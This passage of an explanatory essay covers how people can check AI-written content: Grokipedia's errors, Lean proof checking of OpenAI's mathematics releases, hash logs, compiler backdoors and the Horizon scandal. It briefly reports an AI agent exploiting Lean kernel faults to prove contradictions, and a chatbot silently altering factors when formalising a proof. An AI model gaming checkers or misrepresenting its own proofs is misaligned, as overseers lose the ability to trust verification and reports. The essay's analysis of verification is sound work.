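People with biographies on Grokipedia can check claims that few other readers could. Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". At 5,600 words, the article is eight times as long as Wikipedia's, and it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. The extra length explains only some of the errors. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article, which would contain four at Grokipedia's rate of about one every 175 words.

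Only seven of the 32 errors were hallucinations, by which he means details that Grok seemed to have made up. One was an award from Manhattan College that he never won, and another was the claim that PolitiFact started out by checking statements in the race for mayor of Tampa.

Caulfield, who writes about how to check information, warns against assuming that every AI mistake is a hallucination. Different errors need different checks. If Grok invents an award, a reader who follows the citation will find no award there. If Grok copied the mistake from a newspaper, the citation will seem to confirm it. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger, a co-founder and now critic of Wikipedia, describes several errors in the entry about himself that he traced to bad sources. He thinks Grok lacks the judgment to question a source that conflicts with others.

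Grokipedia's other article on a Bill Adair contains a different kind of mistake, which is even harder to catch by following citations. Grok merged the journalist with a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. The article describes a man who played minor league baseball for 19 years, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then went to university, founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. A reader could confirm many of the sentences one at a time, because they are true of one man or the other. To notice the mistake, the reader would have to compare the dates or find it odd that a baseball manager from 1970 later went to university and founded PolitiFact.

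Adair's count is a single case. He alone decided what was an error, and a subject may object to wording that an outsider would accept. People who find mistakes in their own biographies are also more likely to write about them than people who find none, so we can't estimate the whole site's error rate from published complaints. But most subjects of obscure articles don't write for a living, so errors about them may go unreported.

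People who find errors in articles about themselves may still be unable to get them corrected. Savage (2026), in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, found the basic facts of his life correct but the article otherwise "full of disinformation". An experienced Wikipedia editor read his post and offered to help. Savage's follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026), recounts that she asked Grok to read the post, confirm its claims and correct the article, but Grok replied that she hadn't proposed specific changes to the text. A more precise request might have got further, but a form that asks for evidence is hard to complete when the story is invented, because newspapers rarely report that something never happened.

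On Wikipedia, Savage could have argued his case in public with other editors. In Grokipedia's first weeks, PolitiFact observed that readers couldn't see which edits had been made or tell whether a person or Grok corrected errors. The later log partly fixed this for as long as it was accurate.

### When chatbots cite Grokipedia

People can also get Grokipedia's claims without visiting the site, because chatbots that search the web sometimes use Grokipedia as a source. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives figures from Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 of its answers to 13.6 million prompts, or just under 2 percent, and cited English Wikipedia about eleven times as often.

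The marketing firm Profound found a much smaller share, putting Grokipedia at 0.01 to 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's daily citations. Part of the gap arises because one answer can contain several citations, so a site that appears in 2 percent of answers can have a smaller share of all citations. But this would explain the whole gap only if answers averaged at least a hundred citations, so the two firms must have used very different sets of questions. DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. By all these measures, chatbots cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia.

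The average may matter less than the subjects on which chatbots cite Grokipedia. *Το ChatGPT παραπέμπει στη Grokipedia του Μασκ, ακόμη και για το Ολοκαύτωμα*, an article in the Greek magazine LiFO, describes tests by the *Guardian*. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when the newspaper asked it to repeat well-known falsehoods, such as those about HIV, but it did on more obscure subjects. It repeated claims that the *Guardian* had already shown to be false about the historian Richard Evans, who was an expert witness in a trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. In another answer, it made stronger claims than Wikipedia about an Iranian telephone company's links to the office of Iran's supreme leader.

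These were a few chosen questions, so they don't show how often ChatGPT gets such subjects wrong. But there is reason to expect the pattern. A search on a popular subject finds many good pages, of which Grokipedia's is only one, while on an obscure subject Grokipedia's may be one of the few that address the question. If Wales is right about hallucinations, Grokipedia is also least reliable on obscure subjects.

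OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's answers show their sources, so users can judge them. This helps a user who opens the link and knows what Grokipedia is. But that user is still reading a page written by a language model, and has to follow its citations to find anything a person wrote. During the halt, the user also couldn't tell from the article that nobody was maintaining it.

### Which of these faults other encyclopedias would share

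Grokipedia is the product of one company, so some of its faults may have little to do with AI agents. xAI stopped updating the site without telling anyone, and nothing about language models required that. DiResta and Robertson don't know why the updates stopped. A different owner could announce a halt, keep the feed of edits running and store the log where later rewrites can't affect it. The owner also has partial control over the choice of sources, and could exclude Stormfront with one line in a rules file.

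Any agent that gathers material by searching for a name can merge the biographies of two people who share it. This could also happen in a private wiki like Newton's, which has pages on people. He would probably notice a mix-up about an executive he has covered for years, but he might not notice if the agent gave a minor source someone else's career.

Another encyclopedia would also find it hard to avoid having AI review AI-written articles. Agents can maintain millions of pages cheaply only because no one has to read each change. If the owner asks people to check more changes, the project needs more volunteers, and a shortage of volunteers was the reason for using agents. A sensible compromise would be to have people check the claims that could do the most harm, such as accusations against living people, and have AI check low-risk facts, such as the heights of lakes.

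Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Most LLM wikis are also one person's project, but the owner is usually the main reader. When a script stops running, Newton has a reason to notice and can repair it the same morning. Grokipedia's readers had no easy way to find out that the updates had stopped, and the contributors who did find out couldn't restart them.

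## What can be checked without reading everything

DiResta and Robertson read at most a tiny fraction of Grokipedia's 6 million articles to show that it had stopped updating. With similarly little reading, people can also check, for example, how often a large store's entries are wrong, whether a proof in it is valid, or whether someone has altered its records. But a store that passes one of these checks can still contain many errors of another kind.

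### Sampling

The owner of a wiki can estimate how many of its entries are wrong by checking some at random. If 1 percent were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 entries without finding an error would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

If a reader checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, he can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all the items are wrong. More generally, if he checks n items and finds no errors, he can say with the same confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If he finds three errors in the 300, his best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

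The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the store. Three hundred checks, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each, are as informative about English Wikipedia's 7 million articles as about a wiki of 7,000. Rare errors take much more work to rule out. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one entry in 100,000, the owner would need about 300,000 checks, or 25 working years.

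The owner also needs a reliable way to tell whether each entry he checks is correct. If he notices only half of the errors in the entries he checks, 300 checks that find no errors put the error rate below 2 percent instead of 1. If he compares entries only with their cited sources, he learns how often the agent misreports a source, but not how often the sources are wrong.

Even an error rate of 1 percent would leave about 14 wrong pages among Newton's 1,440, and the sample wouldn't show which ones. The owner also has to keep sampling as the agent rewrites pages.

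A random sample gives every page the same chance of being checked, however few people read it. By Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues' figures for English Wikipedia, about 265 of 300 random pages would come from the less popular group that gets only 12 percent of the views. If the owner instead draws 300 pages in proportion to their views and finds no errors, fewer than 1 percent of *visits* land on a page with an error. But he will almost never check little-read pages like the ones on moths.

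The owner can also sample more heavily from entries where an error would do more harm. If a medical wiki has 100,000 entries and 1,000 of them give drug doses, a simple random sample of 300 entries would include about three with doses, and there is a 5 percent chance that it would include none. The owner could draw a separate sample of 300 dose entries, or make each entry's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by the harm an error would do. Both methods require someone to judge in advance which entries could do the most harm. In XZ Utils, Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, which a reviewer would probably have given a low weight.

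### How a small program can check a huge proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that the program can process. Gonthier's team used one for the four-colour theorem. Lean, a more recent proof assistant, includes a lot of software that searches for proofs and fills in routine steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't have to trust this software, because a part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of logic and rejects it if any step is invalid. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, short enough for experts to audit.

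A simple theorem shows what the kernel leaves unchecked. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. If a = k + k and b = m + m, then

a + b = (k + m) + (k + m),

so a + b is even too. The kernel can confirm each step. But suppose the author had carelessly defined an even number as one that equals k + 0 for some whole number k. Every whole number would then count as even. The kernel would accept a proof of the theorem, which would no longer have anything to do with even numbers.

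So a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviewed any proof. The people involved checked only whether Lean had accepted each proof and whether the statement was the one they intended. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* notes that one way to test a definition is to prove results that should follow from it. For example, anyone who tried to prove that 3 is not even would soon discover the mistake above.

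The amount of reading saved can be very large. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the core of xv6, a small operating system. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and the work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. Nobody has to read the whole proof, but it assumes that a formal model of the processor is correct, and the team found a bug in that model too.

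The kernel can also contain faults. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean's developers fixed four faults in 2026 that AI systems had helped to find, at least one of them in the kernel. An OpenAI agent turned one fault into two ways of proving a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A mathematician was unlikely to hit such a fault by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept may find one. The project described in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids a command that runs long calculations outside the kernel, because users would then have to trust the software that translates the calculation into machine code.

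### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model was given about 4,000 problems, and the resulting manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). About 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

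The first refutations came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong plus or minus sign in one manuscript invalidated an argument there and a construction that two other manuscripts had taken from it. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. On 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, along with corrections to other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

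These numbers don't give an error rate, because the manuscripts that were checked weren't a random sample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

People have been slower to confirm the proofs. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean proof, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the families later that month. It lists several headline proofs that still needed independent checking, and some manuscripts that rely on other, unverified manuscripts.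 It recommends that outsiders check that the Lean code matches the theorems and run it themselves.

Even a correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without saying so, and produced a valid proof that would mislead anyone who took it as a check of the original argument.

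Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, which the company had announced a month before the 722 manuscripts. One bound needs four extra derivatives of a function in the written paper but five in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So mathematicians may have good reason to accept the theorem but not every lemma in the paper, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse one.

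A committee of physicists relied on the same division of labour for a later OpenAI proof, which is not one of the 722. OpenAI announced in October that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, complained that the announcement didn't make clear what "existence" meant. A proof for a small, finite volume would be weaker than one for infinite space.

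On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members had checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released.

### Records that nobody can secretly change

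A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, such that changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string. With the functions now in use, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. A hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, uses this to summarise a whole collection in one short string. A log with eight entries works like this:

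1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. Do the same again, which gives h1234 and h5678, and once more, which gives a single hash called the root.

To confirm that entry 3 is in the log, a reader needs the entry, the published root and three other hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and then combines the result with h5678. If the final hash matches the published root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so for 7 million entries she would need 23, which take up less than a kilobyte. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order.

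Certificate Transparency uses such logs to protect websites. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real site by checking that a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for the site's name. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted them, and Google had no list where it could have seen them. Major browsers now check that a certificate comes with signed promises from public logs to include it. A site's owner can use a program to watch the logs for certificates she never requested.

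A false certificate can still get into a log, and its entry will be as easy to confirm as any other. The log only lets the domain's owner find the certificate. A dishonest log operator could also show browsers one tree and the owner another, which they can detect only by comparing root hashes.

The same technique would have helped with Grokipedia's edit log, in which accepted suggestions later appeared as rejected. If the site had published a root every day, anyone who had kept an old one could have shown that the record had changed. Git, which stores OpenAI's manuscripts and many LLM wikis, works in a related way. Bastounis and colleagues identify the Lean code they examined by the first characters of a hash, so readers can check that they have the same version.

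A record of this kind proves what someone wrote and that it existed by the time others had seen the tree's root, but not that it is true. If an agent wrongly writes that a bridge opened in 1931, the tree will preserve that date unchanged.

### Building the same program twice

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the code that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough to be sure the program is safe.

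Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden behaviors. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both behaviors to that version. The attacker can then delete the code for both from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce a new compiler with the same hidden behaviors.

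David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 called diverse double-compiling, and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare this output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step will probably differ from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates code differently. But that program should behave as the source code specifies, so its output in the second step should be exactly what an untampered version of the suspect compiler would produce. If the suspect compiler contains a trap that isn't in the source, the comparison will reveal a difference.

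The second compiler may have bugs, or even traps of its own, as long as it doesn't add the same trap to this program. This independence assumption would fail if someone had built the second compiler with the suspect one, since it might have inherited the trap. The compilers must also give the same output each time for the same input. Even then, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

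Comparing builds might have helped expose the backdoor in XZ Utils, because the script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public source code. However, release packages often contain extra, automatically generated files, so a difference alone might not have alarmed anyone.

An owner could try something similar with a wiki by having two agents work from the same sources. Their prose would never match word for word, but each could fill in a table of dates and figures, and an ordinary program could compare the tables. If the tables differed, at least one would be wrong, but a match would be much weaker evidence than matching compiler outputs, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

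### Asking another model to check

Most claims in a wiki can't be checked by proof, so owners often want a model to check whether the cited source supports each sentence. Provenance records make this possible by linking each sentence to a particular passage. Checking is then easier than writing the page, because the model only has to compare two short pieces of text.

Such a checker is less useful when errors are rare. In Badalova and Mayr's test, where about a third of the references were bad, the most sensitive citation tool missed only one bad reference but flagged about half of the good ones. If it did equally well on 10,000 references of which only 100 were bad, it would flag about 97 of the bad ones and 5,000 of the good ones, so only one flag in 53 would be correct.

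The tool would still be useful. It would clear about 4,900 references, nearly half of the list, and a person could skip these at little risk because only about three would be bad. But the test included only 33 bad references, so missing just one may have been luck. These tools also check mainly for invented or garbled references. Judging whether a real paper supports a claim is harder, and their scores may overstate how well they would do it.

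Models can also find mistakes in written proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, although the papers' main conclusions survived. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, another OpenAI system, found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof. The three clean reviews, all by one company's models, were very weak evidence that the proof was correct. These cases show that OSVerify can find mistakes that other systems miss, but they don't show how often OSVerify misses mistakes itself.

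### A formal definition of justified reliance

A correct check can go out of date before anyone relies on it. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give the example of Oma, who is renewing her passport with an AI agent's help. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but the agent would be wrong to rely on it when submitting the new one. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites a wiki page after someone has checked it.

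Alglave and Cousot try to define mathematically when a system may rely on a message. They distinguish three bodies of knowledge: the accepted facts and rules of the subject, what the system can derive from its sources, and what it can derive from the messages in front of it. Each may support a claim, its negation, both or neither. A claim counts as reliable only if the system asserts it, a source supports it, and all three bodies support it and not its negation. Acting on the claim is justified only if it is reliable, the evidence is still current, the system has permission, and the proposed change is allowed.

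One result is that a safe rule must refuse an action when the system can't distinguish cases where the action is acceptable from cases where it isn't. Suppose the passport agent can see that a photograph passed its check but not whether Oma has since replaced it. Submitting the application is acceptable only if the photograph is unchanged, so the agent must refuse in both cases. To submit in one case and refuse in the other, it needs another observation, such as the time of the last change to the photograph.

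The definition would let a programmer specify exactly which checks an agent must pass before it acts. But Alglave and Cousot say that whoever builds the application must supply the accepted facts, the interpretation of each message and the links between claims and sources. Their framework doesn't verify any of these. If a model misreads "All but three of the city's 40 stations" and records that the report supports a figure of three, every later step can satisfy the rules for evidence even though the claim is false. The accepted facts might expose the error only if they already include the right number of stations.

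### Who checks the checkers

One objection to all these methods is that every checker needs its own checker. Durán and Formanek had the same problem with tests of simulations and couldn't say where the series of tests ends.

*Keel* (2026) describes a system with one more layer of checking than most. Linux lets users run small programs inside its core if it can first establish that they are safe. For the harder cases, a program can come with a proof of safety, called a certificate, which Keel checks. Keel itself has a proof, checked in Lean, that its logic is sound and that it uses limited time and memory. AI tools helped to write this proof, but its correctness doesn't depend on them. People who trust the proof still have to rely on things they haven't proved, including Lean's kernel, the compiler that built it and the processor that runs it.

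People who rely on a checker still gain a great deal, because they have less to trust. Instead of trusting each new program separately, they can trust one piece of software that checks thousands of programs and is small enough for experts to examine closely. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* makes a similar point about logic. Proofs of safety depend on the consistency of the system in which people write them, which remains an assumption. But every proof in the system shares that assumption, and people can study it on its own, whereas the safety of each new program is a new question.

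Trusting a single kernel also means that a fault in that kernel could affect every proof that relies on it. Checking each proof with several independent checkers reduces this risk. If two checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular bad proof, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. If both copied the same faulty routine, that chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. Independently written checkers for Lean already exist.

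UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted recommended that AI companies not choose individuals to see results first. The group warned that a company could gain credibility from the reputations of the people it chose, and that its choice could be biased. It preferred open publication with Lean proofs and funding for experts to study them, which would let sceptics check the results themselves.

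### Which claims these methods can reach

How much of this is available depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a check can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013 | Whether the claim follows from the definitions | Whether the definitions and statement are the intended ones |
| Measurable | A lake is 412 metres above sea level | Whether a new measurement agrees | Errors that the instruments share, and changes since |
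| Historical | A bridge opened in 1913 | What the surviving documents say and when people wrote them | Whatever the documents omit or get wrong |
| Evaluative | A transport company neglected disabled passengers | The facts behind the judgment | The judgment itself |

Sampling works best for measurable claims, because the checker can often observe the facts directly. It works for historical claims only where good evidence survives. A sample of evaluative claims could show how often informed people agree with the wiki, but not whether the claims are accurate.

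Many sentences combine several kinds of claim. "This drug is safe enough for most patients" depends on a measurable risk and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A trial can establish that 2 percent of patients have a bad reaction, but not whether 2 percent is low enough. A proof assistant can confirm that a program calculates the dose correctly from a patient's weight, but the program will still give the wrong dose if someone enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

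## Why people stop checking, and what they lose

People often skip checks they could easily make, and sometimes that is reasonable. A driver whose satnav has been right for years would waste a lot of time comparing every route with a paper map. But when thousands of people skip the same check, an error can last for years, and sometimes the people who want to check have no way to.

Relying on a system means acting on what it tells you. A commuter who glances at the station clock relies on it, even though she could use her phone instead. Trusting a system means expecting it to be right, so that you feel no need to check. A man may trust an encyclopedia he hasn't opened in years. You can't do without a system if you have no other way to do the job with the time and skills you have. A shopkeeper may suspect that his accounting software is faulty and still have to use it every day because his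 contract requires it.

Asking people whether they trust AI doesn't show how much they rely on it. Everyone in an office could distrust its wiki and still copy from it because a report is due at five.

Unchecked reliance means acting on a claim without checking it or having good evidence that someone else has. A biologist does this if she uses a label from the unreviewed part of UniProt without looking into it. If the label comes from the reviewed part, she has good evidence that it was checked, because a curator evaluated the entry.

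### When a check is worth the trouble

Suppose that checking a claim costs k, and that acting on it if it is false would cost L. If the chance of an error is p, and the check always catches it, the check saves p × L on average. It is therefore worth making only if

p > k / L.

If a check takes 5 minutes and an error would waste 200, it pays when more than 2.5 percent of claims are wrong.

Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 3 percent to 2 percent. At 3 percent, sensible users check every claim and never act on a false one. At 2 percent they stop checking, and one claim in fifty misleads them. The users are better off, because they lose an average of 4 minutes per claim to errors, whereas checking took 5. But other people may be worse off. If the users are doctors, their patients save no time and will suffer from some of the errors.

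The calculation also changes if one person's report corrects the claim for everybody. With n users, a check is worth making for the group if

p > k / (nL).

The error rate above which a check saves more time than it takes drops from 2.5 percent for one user to 0.025 percent for 100 users. If the error rate is 1 percent, a check takes one person 5 minutes and saves the group of 100 an average of 200 minutes. Only 2 of those 200 minutes are the checker's own, so people who consider only their own time won't check. Adding users increases the time a check saves the group, but not the time it saves the checker.

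This doesn't always happen. The owner of a private wiki gets the whole benefit of checking it. Many Wikipedia editors seem to enjoy correcting things, so for them k is close to zero. Some readers, such as a journalist about to print an accusation, have much more to lose than others. A few such readers can keep a store accurate for everyone else, provided somebody acts on their reports, which nobody did during the Grokipedia halt.

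People also have to guess p, and those who don't check tend to guess too low. Suppose 4 percent of a wiki's claims are wrong, but only one error in ten causes trouble that a user notices. He will notice errors in 0.4 percent of claims, decide that checking isn't worth 5 minutes, and never gather the evidence that would change his mind. Checking one claim in twenty at random would correct his estimate and take an average of 15 seconds per claim.

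### The Post Office and its accounting software

The subpostmasters who ran Post Office branches had the most reason to check Horizon, the branches' accounting software, but they couldn't get into it. The software, supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes reported that money was missing when none was. Its errors led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent subpostmasters, according to Dillon in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

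English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A court would therefore accept a shortfall in the computer's records as real unless the defendant could show that the system was faulty (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*).

Section 69 of a 1984 act used to require anyone who wanted to use computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, later decided that this rule "serves no useful purpose". The commission and most of the people it consulted thought it would be fair to presume that computers were working properly.

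Such a presumption is reasonable for most of what computers record. But prosecutors pick the records in which something seems to be wrong, and errors are far more common among those. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in one year 20 subpostmasters steal money while the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one branch in 500. The software is correct for 99.8 percent of branches, but it has produced 20 false shortfalls, so only half of the subpostmasters with a recorded shortfall are thieves. These numbers are hypothetical, but about half of the recorded shortfalls will be false whenever theft is about as rare as software errors.

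The defendants could seldom prove that the software was at fault. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence they would need is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster knew her own branch and had every reason to investigate, but she couldn't examine the software. The Post Office was in a much better position to investigate, but an undetected error mainly harmed the subpostmaster, and the Post Office stood to lose a great deal if the faults came out.

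Each defendant also saw only the shortfalls in her own branch, and couldn't easily find out that other branches had the same problem. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and a group of them organised that September. In 2015 the Post Office sacked Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic investigators. It then spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

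### The law on computer evidence in 2026

The presumption remained in force after the scandal. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change it, and the justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence, in the words of a Ministry of Justice press release. The House of Lords debated the matter the next year as part of a bill about victims and courts.

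On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, a supporter, believed after meeting the minister that she would instead deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. He also told the Lords that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence, and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

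On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft was narrower than Chakrabarti's amendment and was meant to make people comply with existing conditions on hearsay and other evidence from computers. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged.

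The committee's concern about cost is fair. If every shop had to prove that its till was working, trials would take longer and few innocent people would benefit. But Chakrabarti's amendment asked for proof only where someone could reasonably challenge the evidence, which is where errors are most likely. It left open a question that Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate, according to Hansard, about how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

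### When there is more to check than people can read

Sometimes everyone wants to check, but there aren't enough people to do it. Suppose a team has ten hours a day to review changes to its software and receives 20 changes a day, so each gets half an hour. If AI agents raise the number to 60, the reviewers can spend ten minutes on each change, or half an hour on a third of them and leave the rest unread. Hiring more reviewers would use up part of the saving the agents were meant to bring.

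The team could use a second model for the first look, but the two models may make the same mistakes. The team could also save its time for the changes that could do the most harm, if somebody can recognise them in advance.

Less reading doesn't necessarily mean more errors. If a team's output triples while the share of changes it later has to undo stays the same, quality may have held up, perhaps because the agents write better code or the old reviews caught little. But that share includes only the faults someone noticed, and people who review less may notice less. The team could check by adding known faults to a test copy of the software and seeing how many the reviewers catch, much as Jones and colleagues added errors to a gene database.

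### Answers that seem to need no checking

The form of an answer may also affect whether people check it. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare and decide which to believe, while a chatbot writes one answer. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that plausible wording then takes the place of judgment, a condition it calls "Epistemia" and describes as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

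They begin with the way language models predict text, which treats true and false continuations alike. They conclude that a hallucination is a normal product of the system, not a malfunction. A larger model writes more fluently, but in their view it still has no access to whether a sentence is true. They think that letting a model search for documents makes it more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

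This account of the machine doesn't establish much about the reader, who on a reliabilist view may still be justified in believing a system that is usually right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also seem too quick to dismiss search, because a link to a document gives the reader something to check, although many readers won't open it.

People also judged text by its appearance before chatbots. The raters in Kumar and colleagues' study of Wikipedia hoaxes were too suspicious of short articles and ones with few links. With a chatbot, though, the reader no longer sees the sources disagree. If three of ten search results give a different date for a battle, most readers will realise there is something to look into, but a reader who sees only one date in a chatbot's answer has no such hint.

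To test whether people really judge less, researchers could give one group a false claim in a chatbot's answer and another group the same claim in one of ten search results. They could then count how many people in each group act on it.

### What happens to the skill of checking

To check a claim, a person needs to know something about the subject, and people usually learn a subject by doing the work themselves. If AI does the work, they may end up unable to check it.

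Studies of programmers give some reason to worry. Engineers in a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), reported reading documentation less often when they used AI. The survey also describes engineers as learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) collected 13 reports from junior developers, most of whom thought that learning with AI was shallower. In 12 of the reports, they no longer asked senior colleagues questions such as which library to use, because AI answered them. They still asked about the project itself, but their senior colleagues had fewer chances to notice what they hadn't understood.

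These are people's impressions of their own learning, and earlier impressions were more favourable. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), an overwhelming majority of survey respondents (119) said they used AI to learn new technologies. Some participants felt more confident about trying unfamiliar tools, but many respondents found it harder to understand a new technology that way.

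Testing people after taking the AI away is more informative. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's performance on the task in front of them, while their later performance without it stays the same or gets worse. The results vary greatly with how the AI is set up to help. For example, a tutor that asks the student for the next step leaves more of the work to the student than one that gives the solution.

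Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. An engineer who worked for ten years without AI may be rusty, but she knows what a good answer looks like and can probably recover her skill with practice. Someone who has always used AI may never have learned the skill, and may not realise what is missing.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

People who work something out for themselves often help others too, for example by posting the solution. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if AI gave people less reason to work things out themselves. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

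The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one will need the money. It makes these assumptions:

- People need both kinds. Knowing your own situation is worth nothing without general knowledge.
- The same effort produces both. An investor who reads about bonds also works out what she wants from them.
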